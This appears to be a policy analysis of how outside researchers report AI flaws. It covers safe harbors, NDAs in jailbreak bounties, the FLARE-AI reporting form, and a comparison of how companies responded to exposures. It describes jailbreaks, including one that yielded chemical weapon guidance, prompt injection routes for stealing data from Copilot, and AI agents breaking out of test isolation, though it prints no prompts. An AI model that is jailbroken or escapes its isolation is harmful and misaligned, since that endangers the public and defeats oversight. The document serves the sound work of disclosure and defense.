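Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two promises. Under the first, a legal safe harbor, a company would commit not to sue good-faith researchers under either law, to waive the terms of service that forbid their tests, and to speak up for them if someone else sued. Under the second, a technical safe harbor, it would make reasonable efforts not to penalize these researchers' accounts, offer an appeal after a suspension, and restore accounts it had suspended by mistake. In return, researchers would respect users' privacy,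 avoid disrupting the service, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

The hardest part is telling a researcher from a criminal who claims to be one. The proposal bases protection on what people did, judged after the fact, so a university affiliation alone is not enough. It also denies companies the sole power to decide who acted in good faith, which Meta and Anthropic had reserved for themselves. For account access, it suggests that companies let universities or nonprofits vouch for researchers, or at least provide a fair appeal. None of this would protect anyone from criminal charges, which matters most for image generators because making some images is a crime whatever the purpose.

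Before the paper was published, OpenAI read an early draft and responded by extending its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and academic research on model safety, though the exact scope stayed unclear. More than 350 researchers and advocates then signed an open letter supporting the idea. According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), written by several of the same people, no major developer offered comprehensive protection almost a year later. Many of these companies had promised the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems.

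On January 20, 2026, the bug bounty platform HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard safe harbor for AI research that its customers can adopt. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support researchers if third parties sue them. Under HackerOne's guidelines, a company can't withdraw the protection retroactively or decide alone what counts as good faith.

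HackerOne's lawyers were concerned about a gap in the Justice Department's 2022 policy, which covers people who look for a "security flaw or vulnerability". A chatbot that gives racist answers may have neither. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*). HackerOne had asked the department for guidance before writing its own terms.

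The new safe harbor is narrower than the 2024 proposal. Its listed commitments do not include keeping a researcher's account open. A company can display the badge and still refuse jailbreak reports, because the safe harbor does not change the scope of its bounty program. The safe harbor covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls, so someone who tests a retailer's chatbot may also need a promise from the developer of the underlying model. New HackerOne programs include its older safe harbor for ordinary software by default, but customers have to opt in to the AI version, and the launch announcement did not name any that had.

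The academic proposals clearly influenced HackerOne, whose *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* lists the 2025 paper on third-party flaw disclosure and a memo by Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) among the recommendations the company followed. But HackerOne needed little persuading, since its staff had helped write the 2025 paper and it earns money when companies invite outsiders to test their products.

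### Silence as the price of reporting

In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave argued that researchers who find a dangerous jailbreak still have no good way to report it. Both have found such jailbreaks. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for OpenAI and other developers, so he has an interest in better reporting channels and in staying on good terms with the companies he criticizes.

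Their first complaint is that most companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), leave jailbreaks out of their reporting programs. SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper wrote to that address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

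OpenAI and Anthropic offer bounties for jailbreaks that could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but a researcher must be accepted and sign an NDA. Under OpenAI's terms, "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." These contracts also make it unclear whether a researcher may warn a second company whose model has the same flaw. A researcher who is turned down or refuses to sign can email someone they know at the company, post the jailbreak on social media or keep quiet. Anthropic's program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, however, requires no NDA.

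Software companies have also begun adding NDAs to their bug bounties, and legal scholars have warned that this erodes coordinated disclosure. AI companies therefore copied a recent and disputed practice rather than the older custom of a few months' embargo. Katie Moussouris asked why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organization what is wrong with it, especially when they may not be paid.

The third complaint is that companies grade the reports themselves, often by criteria they do not publish. A company that advertises its model's resistance to attack has a reason to call a successful jailbreak minor. Gleave writes that even with FAR.AI's contacts, developers listen but dispute how serious a flaw is and set their own timetable for fixing it. Researchers have the opposite incentive, because a severe flaw earns them more money and attention. An independent grader would protect both sides.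 Software has something close to one in the US National Vulnerability Database, which gave EchoLeak a lower score than Microsoft did.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some companies don't answer reports because they fear lawsuits, since a written record of a known danger could help a plaintiff prove negligence. That is plausible, but they offer no case in which a company ignored a report for this reason. Companies might also fail to answer because they have too few staff to handle reports, and outsiders couldn't tell the difference.

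They want NDAs to cover the full prompts and harmful answers, but to let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable wait. Researchers would also be free to tell governments and other affected companies about the flaws. They want each company to publish its grading criteria, ideally with an appeal to an independent expert, and to accept reports all year instead of only during short campaigns.

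### The companies' case

Keeping methods secret is easier to justify in AI than in much of software. An attacker usually needs some skill to turn a published software flaw into a working attack, but anyone can paste in a published jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave themselves cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking so that AI models will help them design explosives and plan attacks. A prompt that gets usable instructions for a chemical weapon should probably stay secret for as long as it works on any widely available model. But the risk of misuse is a much weaker reason to forbid a researcher to mention, a year after a flaw was fixed, that it existed.

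Google objects to jailbreak disclosure programs on other grounds. It says fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and prefers that people use the reporting buttons in its products. In the policies Piao and colleagues collected, Google added that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing all jailbreaks may be impossible. OpenAI similarly wrote that problems with a model's behavior are not separate vulnerabilities that it can fix directly.

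Google is right about jailbreaks as a whole. No company has made a model that nobody can jailbreak, and Mindgard got around OpenAI's fix for its image prompt with small changes in wording. But companies can often block a particular technique quickly. Anthropic trained a classifier against Amazon's technique in less than three weeks, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to methods that can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Google's argument supports giving companies longer to fix the underlying problem, but they still need to learn which techniques work, and Google's buttons are a poor way to collect that information. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them, they could mark an answer as unsafe but couldn't explain the method, and they got no acknowledgment. Google's point about the user's own session also fails when the user is the danger, as with someone who wants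 a weapon.

A more practical objection is the volume of reports. According to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*, companies are tightening their checks on submissions because AI tools produce so many. A program that paid for every rude answer would be overwhelmed, and OpenAI reasonably excludes jailbreaks that yield only bad language or facts anyone can find with a search engine. Programs therefore need a threshold of harm. OpenAI's public program already makes case-by-case exceptions for flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a clear fix, so it could in principle apply the same test to jailbreaks.

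### One flaw, many companies

The jailbreak that Mindgard reported to OpenAI in May 2026 also worked on Grok in July. Flaws often transfer between similar models. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by 34 authors from 24 organizations, including Google and Microsoft, proposed a system for reporting such flaws. As Longpre and Appel summarize it, researchers would fill out a standard flaw report, and developers would offer safe harbor and pay bounties for safety flaws as well as security flaws. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to everyone affected, set the embargo for sensitive flaws, and handle requests to extend it.

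In July 2026, some of the same researchers released FLARE-AI, which puts the reporting part of this plan into practice. To design it, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts and surveyed 12 existing reporting systems run by AI developers, security bodies and incident databases. Nine of the 12 allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organizations, but only three let people report anonymously: Anthropic's, CERT's and the AI Incident Database's. Among the nine that allowed public disclosure, the developers' forms were for security vulnerabilities, not weapons jailbreaks, so they do not contradict the complaint about NDAs.

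The forms had between seven and 53 fields and used different categories, so a researcher who found one flaw in four models might have to describe it four ways. Most still did not collect the information developers needed. Anthropic cannot tell from a report that names only "Claude" which version was involved, or whether the user reached it through the website or another company's product.

FLARE-AI replaces these forms with one. In outline, it works like this:

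1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions. Has the flaw already caused harm? Could someone with bad intent use it? Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?
2. If the answer to the last question is yes, the form stops and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing or sending such evidence can be a crime.
3. Otherwise the form shows only the questions that fit the case. Six fields are compulsory, and a detailed report can have up to 30.
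4. Once the reporter names the product, the form links to the company policies that the flaw may violate and suggests who should receive the report.
5. The form produces a report that other organizations' software can read and sort. The reporter can download it and stop there, or choose recipients from dozens of developers, agencies and databases and send it to all of them at once.

FLARE-AI does not store the reports, so it does not create a central collection of unfixed flaws for attackers to steal. It can also send reports to the CERT Coordination Center, which already coordinates repairs of software flaws that affect several companies.

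The tool makes reporting easier but doesn't oblige anyone to act, so a company that excludes jailbreaks can still ignore a well-organized report. Security researchers tried early versions on real flaws and had confusing questions changed, but Longpre and colleagues leave to future work the important test of whether more flaws get reported and fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would go further by grading each report, notifying governments as well as companies, paying the finder from a fund supported by the developers, and publishing how long each developer took to fix its flaws.

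### Which software rules fit AI

Private notice, a named contact, a safe harbor and a neutral coordinator can work for AI much as they do for software, because they govern how people treat one another. Rules that depend on how software behaves need more adaptation.

Someone who reports a software flaw normally supplies steps that reproduce it every time. A language model can answer the same prompt differently on each run, and Meta has cited a lack of consistent reproduction as a reason to exclude some reports. Under the 2025 proposal, researchers would instead state how often a bad answer appears. OpenAI's safety bounty accepts a prompt injection only if it works at least 50% of the time, a rule that is easy to check but excludes some dangerous attacks. If an attack works one time in ten and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of succeeding at least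 once.

Variation also makes it harder to confirm a repair. After a software patch, a researcher can rerun the exploit and usually see at once whether that route is closed. But a jailbreak that fails 20 times in a row after a fix could still have a true success rate as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. Checking a repair therefore takes many attempts, as well as new wordings, so the technical safe harbor matters more in AI because it keeps the company from suspending a researcher's account for this testing.

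An embargo that lasts until the company fixes the flaw also works badly if every fix is partial, because the company can always say it is still working on the problem. A fixed deadline, like Project Zero's, keeps the company from using this to delay publication. Companies that run their models on their own servers can update them for every user at once, so they don't need the extra weeks that software makers wanted for customers to install a patch. But if anyone can download a model, its developer can't recall the copies.

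Some software maintainers now doubt that embargoes are worth keeping for flaws that AI helped find. In a May 2026 discussion on a mailing list archived by Openwall (2026), one participant proposed assuming that others could easily find any such flaw too. Many jailbreaks may be just as easy to find. Research by Barton-Cooper or Gleave found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques, so keeping any one of them secret protects little. Even a short delay may help when a jailbreak involves weapons, though. The researcher can still publish the date of the report, the attack's success rate before and after the fix, and the company's response without printing the prompt.

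## What makes companies change: the cases compared

A company can receive a clear report through the proper channel and still do nothing. In these eight cases, the first change came between a day and about three years after the exposure, and nobody can clearly trace any change at Northpointe to ProPublica's investigation.

| Case | Who exposed the flaw, and their access | First reply | Time to first change | Kind of change | Strongest outside pressure | Did later tests show it held? |
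|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's software | Independent researchers using the public product | Denied a flaw | About three years | Faster patches, then a new way of building software | Customers alarmed by worms | The practice lasted, but the gain in security is hard to measure |
| COMPAS | Journalists with public records | Rejected the finding | None clearly tied to the exposure | Court-ordered warnings | A defendant's appeal | Nothing to retest |
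| Facial analysis | Academics with a customer's access | IBM and Microsoft said work was under way. Megvii did not answer | Two to six months | Retrained products | Press coverage of named rivals | Yes, in 2018 and 2019 |
| Prompt injection in Copilot | Security researchers using the product | Closed one report as minor, took another seriously at once | Four to six months per report from 2024 | Blocked routes for stolen data | Nervous business customers | Researchers kept finding new routes |
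| Chatbots and children | A reporter with an internal document, parents with chat records, nonprofits with test accounts | Meta called its rule an error. OpenAI said its work was ongoing | Days at Meta, five weeks at OpenAI after a lawsuit | Deleted rules, parental controls, age limits | Families' lawsuits | Only partly, in two tests in 2026 |
| Sexualized images | Victims and researchers who saw public posts, and a startup testing ChatGPT | Musk laughed. OpenAI apparently did not answer the startup | About two weeks at X, at least two and a half at OpenAI | Limits on one feature, blocked prompts | Threatened national bans for X, a BBC story for OpenAI | Mostly on Grok's public account. OpenAI's fix soon failed |
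| Claude Fable 5 | Amazon researchers with a partner's access | Called the flaw minor | One day to withdrawal, under three weeks to a new safeguard | New classifier, public reporting program | US export controls | No published outside retest. Anthropic loosened the limit in September |
| Agent break-ins | Hugging Face from its own records, METR by invitation, reporters | OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their own. Meta blamed a contractor | Days to five weeks | Monitoring and tighter isolation during tests | Publicity and the prospect of lawsuits | Too early. METR found gaps in October |

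Companies' first replies did not reliably predict what they did next. Microsoft denied in 1997 that a password tool exploited a flaw, but five years later it changed how it built software. Anthropic called Amazon's finding minor but still trained a classifier to block it. Popchanovska and colleagues draw on a theory of crisis communication that may explain this. In that theory, companies deny, play down or apologize depending on how much responsibility the public assigns to them, so a first reply may reveal little about what the engineers plan to do.

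*The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) examined 40 campaigns to end the use of an algorithm and found many algorithm owners who denied a problem and then backed down. When an Instagram user described harmful advice from Tessa, the chatbot of a US eating disorders charity, the charity's vice president of communications accused her of lying in a comment. After other users objected, the vice president deleted the comment and retracted the accusation.

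### The company's calculation

Arora and colleagues, who found that disclosure made software vendors patch sooner, started from a model of the vendor's choice. The company picks the time t at which it will release a fix, and it wants this total to be as small as possible:

C(t) + λL(t)

C is the cost of making the fix, which falls if the company takes more time. L is the harm to customers, which grows while the flaw remains unfixed. λ is the share of that harm that the company bears, for example through lost sales.

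In this example with invented numbers, t is in days, money is in thousands of dollars, C = 900/t, L = 4t and λ = 0.25. The company then minimizes 900/t + t. Waiting one more day saves it about 900/t² thousand dollars and costs it $1,000. These amounts are equal at t = 30, so the company fixes the flaw in 30 days.

Now suppose someone publishes the flaw, attackers start using it, and L rises to 16t. The company's share of the harm becomes 4t, and the best date moves to day 15. A law that made the company pay for all the original harm, raising λ to 1, would also move the date to day 15.

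| | Days to fix | Cost of the fix | Harm to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside pressure | 30 | $30,000 | $120,000 |
| Disclosure that raises L | 15 | $60,000 | $240,000 |
| Liability that raises λ | 15 | $60,000 | $60,000 |

The company moves equally fast in the last two rows, but customers suffer four times as much harm under disclosure. They are worse off than if nobody had published anything, which is roughly what Scott Culp of Microsoft feared in 2001. A threat to publish on a fixed date avoids this problem if the company meets the deadline, because the threat brings the earlier fix without helping attackers.

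Most of the AI exposures raised λ instead. Reuters' story about Meta's rules made Meta bear more of the consequences of having such rules, without teaching anyone how to harm a child. A working jailbreak posted online is closer to the case in the second row.

Some evidence suggests that λ matters in practice. *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities* (Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues, 2012) found that vendors patched faster when they faced pressure from legislation. Vendors also patched sooner when a flaw exposed or altered data than when it made a system unavailable, as the model would predict if stolen data does more damage than an outage.

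### Where AI departs from the model

In the model, a fix ends the harm, but a fix for prompt injection or jailbreaks removes only part of L. The company therefore has no clear finish date. It has to keep deciding how much more to spend, and it can stop when its critics lose interest.

The model also includes only harm to customers. The women strangers digitally undressed with Grok weren't necessarily xAI customers, and the defendants scored by COMPAS had not bought it. A company may lose almost nothing when its product harms such people unless a court or government makes it pay.

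Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, found a similar pattern in the warnings that companies give investors. US securities law requires companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. For each of 1,901 AI incidents, the researchers checked whether the company involved had disclosed that type of risk beforehand or did so in its next filing. In half of the incidents, the company did neither.

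The filings covered 67% of incidents in which a system failed, made errors or came under attack, but only 2% of those that damaged public information, democratic processes or the distribution of power. For example, Alphabet had warned of the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Matching incidents to 24 narrow types of risk is fairly strict, but 26% of the incidents would still be uncovered if a warning about any AI harm counted. The filings show which harms a company expects to pay for, so they are only indirect evidence of which ones it will fix.

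Finally, in the model the company pays for a fix once, but a fix that makes a product less useful costs money every day. In the illustration, the company bears $1,000 of harm for each day it waits. If the fix would reduce sales by more than $1,000 a day, the company's cheapest choice is never to release it. Full liability would raise that threshold to $4,000 a day. Anthropic's new classifier annoyed programmers, and Character.AI gave up users by banning open-ended chat for minors. Both companies were under heavy outside pressure when they acted.

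### Measurement, naming and press

Precise, repeatable findings did not always persuade companies to change, and companies sometimes changed without them. ProPublica published its data and calculations, but Northpointe still rejected the result. Meta deleted the passages within days of Reuters asking about them, although Reuters had measured nothing. Measurements helped most when both sides agreed on what counted as an error, as they did in the Gender Shades case but not in the COMPAS case.

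Repeatable tests are more useful later, when someone wants to know whether a change has lasted, but they are hard to achieve. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) tried to reproduce earlier audits and found that researchers often published incomplete code or none. TikTok also kept changing, so published code often needed more work before it could be used.

In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) reviewed 341 academic audit studies and audits by journalists, campaigners, governments, law firms and consultants. They concluded that only some audits lead to consequences, and that an audit is more effective if it names its target and makes specific demands. Their example of a vague audit is one that the hiring-software company HireVue commissioned from the consultancy ORCAA. HireVue defined the scope, and critics later accused it of misrepresenting the analysis. HireVue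 announced changes, including an end to facial analysis, only after a privacy group complained to the US Federal Trade Commission.

Naming a company does not guarantee a response. *From Incidents to Insights* found that incidents with an identifiable company did not lead to more accountability than others. Naming several rivals at once may work better, but Gender Shades is the only one of the eight cases that tested this. The evidence on whether companies respond to problems at a rival is mixed. OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face led Anthropic to search its own records, but a jailbreak that Mindgard had publicized in ChatGPT still worked on Grok a month later.

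Press attention has a better record. OpenAI responded to the BBC after apparently leaving Mindgard's report unanswered for weeks. *The Fall of an Algorithm* studied 40 campaigns and found that widely seen criticism was more likely to get a prompt answer, while disputes settled in private were less likely to end with the algorithm being repaired or withdrawn. Zoom, for instance, responded to complaints that its virtual backgrounds worked badly for people with darker skin only after one went viral. It then invited the man who had made that complaint to a call, which convinced him that the company was serious, but the public never learned what it had promised him.

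Birhane and colleagues also rated journalism as the most effective kind of audit, but their method of comparison favors it. They looked closely at two news organizations chosen for their prominence, ProPublica and The Markup, and compared them with hundreds of ordinary academic papers. They count the COMPAS investigation as a success, which it was for research. Deborah Raji, who ran the follow-up to Gender Shades, also co-authored this review and two other studies discussed below, so the agreement among these studies is weaker support than it looks.

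Press coverage often changes practice by getting someone else to act. Oregon's human services department had been piloting a tool for predicting child maltreatment for four years when it dropped the tool, two weeks after an Associated Press story. Senator Ron Wyden had contacted the department immediately after the story with questions about racial bias. COMPAS got at least as much coverage, but the officials who could have dropped it wanted to keep it.

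### Customers, courts and governments

Customers pressure a company mainly when they could be harmed themselves. Microsoft's customers were at risk, but the buyers of COMPAS were not, and some of Grok's users were committing the abuse.

*The Fall of an Algorithm* reports the same difference. Consumer products were abandoned faster than systems that organizations used on people who might not know about them. Stand-alone products such as chatbots were also easier to give up than an algorithm that an agency had built its procedures around. And a vendor that loses one customer can keep selling to others. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, which predicted where crimes would occur, its maker renamed itself Geolitica and still had contracts with dozens of US cities.

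A company's response also depends on who was harmed. *From Incidents to Insights* offers tentative evidence that organizations harmed by AI get fuller responses, such as a formal investigation, while individual users are more likely to get a blog post. Hugging Face could analyze the attack on its own servers and go to the police, which a teenager who gets dangerous advice from a chatbot can't do.

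Courts and governments produced the fastest changes in the table. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 within hours of the government's order, X restricted Grok as countries threatened to block it, and OpenAI promised parental controls on the day the Raine family sued. But in all the campaigns where a court or regulator ended the use of an algorithm, the final decision took much longer than a voluntary withdrawal, often several years. Lawyers for disabled people in Idaho, whose home care an algorithm had cut, spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts before they got a settlement.

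Companies therefore seem to react more to the prospect of a ruling than to the ruling itself, so the threat has to be credible. According to *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021), people filed close to 700 lawsuits to make Yelp change its review-filtering software, and none succeeded. The threat to Character.AI was more credible because a judge had let most of the first family's case proceed.

Public authorities have a clearer record of imposing penalties than private plaintiffs. Xiao and colleagues found punishments, such as fines or bans, in 114 of their 1,060 incidents, and regulators or other government bodies imposed them in 101 of those cases. But courts can protect a product, as the Loomis ruling did for COMPAS.

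### Cheap fixes and helpful insiders

Companies tend to respond quickly when a problem is easy to fix, though the response is often shallow. Meta could delete a few passages from a document in a day, but retraining its chatbots took more work and came later. OpenAI could quickly block the prompt that Mindgard had sent, but Mindgard could reword it just as quickly. In the COMPAS dispute, by contrast, no quick fix could have satisfied both definitions of fairness.

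Companies sometimes make expensive repairs. Several hundred US hospitals used Epic's software for predicting sepsis. After independent investigations found flaws in it, Epic rebuilt it with different inputs and a different definition of sepsis, and recommended that each hospital train the new version on its own patients' data. Epic's customers had to treat those patients, so they probably cared far more about the errors than the buyers of COMPAS did.

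The influence of sympathetic employees is the hardest factor to judge, because companies seldom reveal their internal arguments. Microsoft's fairness researchers may have helped get its facial analysis fixed, but employees can also lose these arguments. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes how Google dismissed researchers on its own AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models. It also cites reports that Facebook suppressed its researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation.

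Knowledge inside a company also helps little unless it reaches the people who can act on it, as OpenAI learned after one of its teams saw an agent using a message board in May. A published finding is harder for managers to overlook, and it gives employees who already agree with the critics evidence to cite.

### Whether companies would have changed anyway

In several cases the company had started working on the change before the exposure, as with IBM's new facial analysis service and probably OpenAI's parental controls. AI products also improve quickly. A skeptic could reasonably say that the famous exposures came shortly before changes that were coming anyway.

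The best counterevidence comes from Clarifai, a smaller competitor of Microsoft and Amazon. Earlier audits had publicly tested the two larger companies on gender, but not Clarifai. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested products from all three in October 2019, using photographs of 80 celebrities, with equal numbers of darker- and lighter-skinned men and women.

| Gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-served groups | Guessing gender | Guessing age |
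|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, named in 2018 | 0.25 points | 29.47 points |
| Amazon, named in 2019 | 0.50 points | 29.10 points |
| Clarifai, not named | 19.10 points | 11.21 points |

Twenty months after newspapers reported on Gender Shades, Clarifai was still selling a product with a 19-point gap on the task the audit had publicized. If progress in the technology had been enough to close such gaps, Clarifai's should have closed too. Clarifai is only one company, and its product was less accurate overall, so it may have had fewer engineers. But Amazon and Kairos had shown the same pattern in 2018, before anyone published results about them.

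NIST regularly tested face recognition but did not compare demographic groups until after Gender Shades, according to *Outsider Oversight*. Brundage and colleagues give two reasons why AI developers' own evaluations also tend to fall short. Developers cannot foresee all the risks their systems create for others, and they have to decide whether a product is too risky to release while competing to release it. Anthropic illustrated the first problem when it missed break-ins in its own records for months.

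The objection is right that some companies would have acted eventually without exposure. But exposure may lead them to act months sooner, which spares people who would have suffered in that time.

### Fixing what was tested and little else

Raji and colleagues suggest a second objection, that audits may give companies a reason to improve only on the tasks the audits cover. The celebrity test is also the best evidence for this. Microsoft and Amazon had almost eliminated the gap on gender, which outsiders had tested, but had gaps of about 29 points on age, an untested attribute.

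The age figures need some caution because nobody had measured accuracy on age before, and it may have been even worse in 2017. Age is also harder to guess than gender. Amazon's product was right only 58% of the time, even when the researchers counted any answer within eight years as correct. But other cases fit the objection. Microsoft closed the routes out of Copilot one after another, X restricted Grok's public account before its app, and Anthropic opened its new reporting program to cybersecurity jailbreaks but not to biological ones.

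On the other hand, the products' accuracy at identifying gender carried over to new faces, which is evidence against an older suspicion that companies had only tuned them to portraits of politicians. This is a fairly easy test, because Microsoft and Amazon both sell software that recognizes celebrities by name and may have trained their products on pictures of the same people. Even so, a narrow fix that works on new examples is worth having if the failure was harmful.

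Outsiders can also choose tests that are harder to pass with a narrow fix. They can keep their examples secret, test related tasks, and retest with new wording. Or they can examine the company's procedures as well as its product's behavior. *Saving Face* cites studies of tax audits in Australia and Malaysia, where auditors checked companies' internal procedures and not just the documents they submitted. The companies then paid more of their tax. METR's October 2026 review of OpenAI's monitoring was an audit of this kind. OpenAI responded by monitoring more of its training, which should help against misbehavior that nobody has tested for.

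Specific audits have more effect than broad reviews, which companies can easily answer with general promises. But a company can present a good result on a narrow test as proof that the whole product is sound. Clearview AI, for example, claimed that its face recognition was 100% accurate for all groups when tested with a method that the American Civil Liberties Union had used. That did not address the main complaint against Clearview, which was about how it had collected the images of faces.

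### Exposure and secrecy

A company embarrassed by its own documents may write fewer of them. After a reporter obtained a rulebook that Meta's lawyers had approved, a cautious lawyer at another company might conclude that such rules should stay unwritten. Companies can also shut researchers out, as X did when it refused to give data to AlgorithmWatch and sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate. METR's investigators admitted they worried that harsh findings would discourage future invitations.

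There is little direct evidence for this objection, but there would be little even if it were right, because outsiders can't count memos that were never written. Some evidence points the other way. After the break-ins, OpenAI let METR read its agents' reasoning, and Anthropic then offered broader terms. Records can also help a company. Xiao and colleagues describe how Tesla, when sued over a crash, released the vehicle's logs to argue that the driver was at fault. Companies also had little openness to lose, since they themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to company filings.

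A stronger reply is that governments can require both the records and the access, so that a company can't respond to criticism by withholding them. *Outsider Oversight* surveyed audit systems in fields such as finance, food and health care, and in every one the auditors had some way to see confidential information. There are a few examples of such access in AI. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes how DUO, a public body that awards student grants, gave outside auditors the data and documents for one of its algorithms. The auditors showed that the algorithm discriminated, and the people affected got some redress.

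Mandatory disclosure can reduce harm. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. But companies can also satisfy such a rule with standard wording. After the US securities regulator issued guidance on disclosing cybersecurity risks in 2011, companies began to list them whether or not they were especially exposed, so the warnings became less useful for predicting breaches. The EU's AI Act avoids this problem by requiring companies to report actual serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but they have to report them only to the authorities, not to the public.
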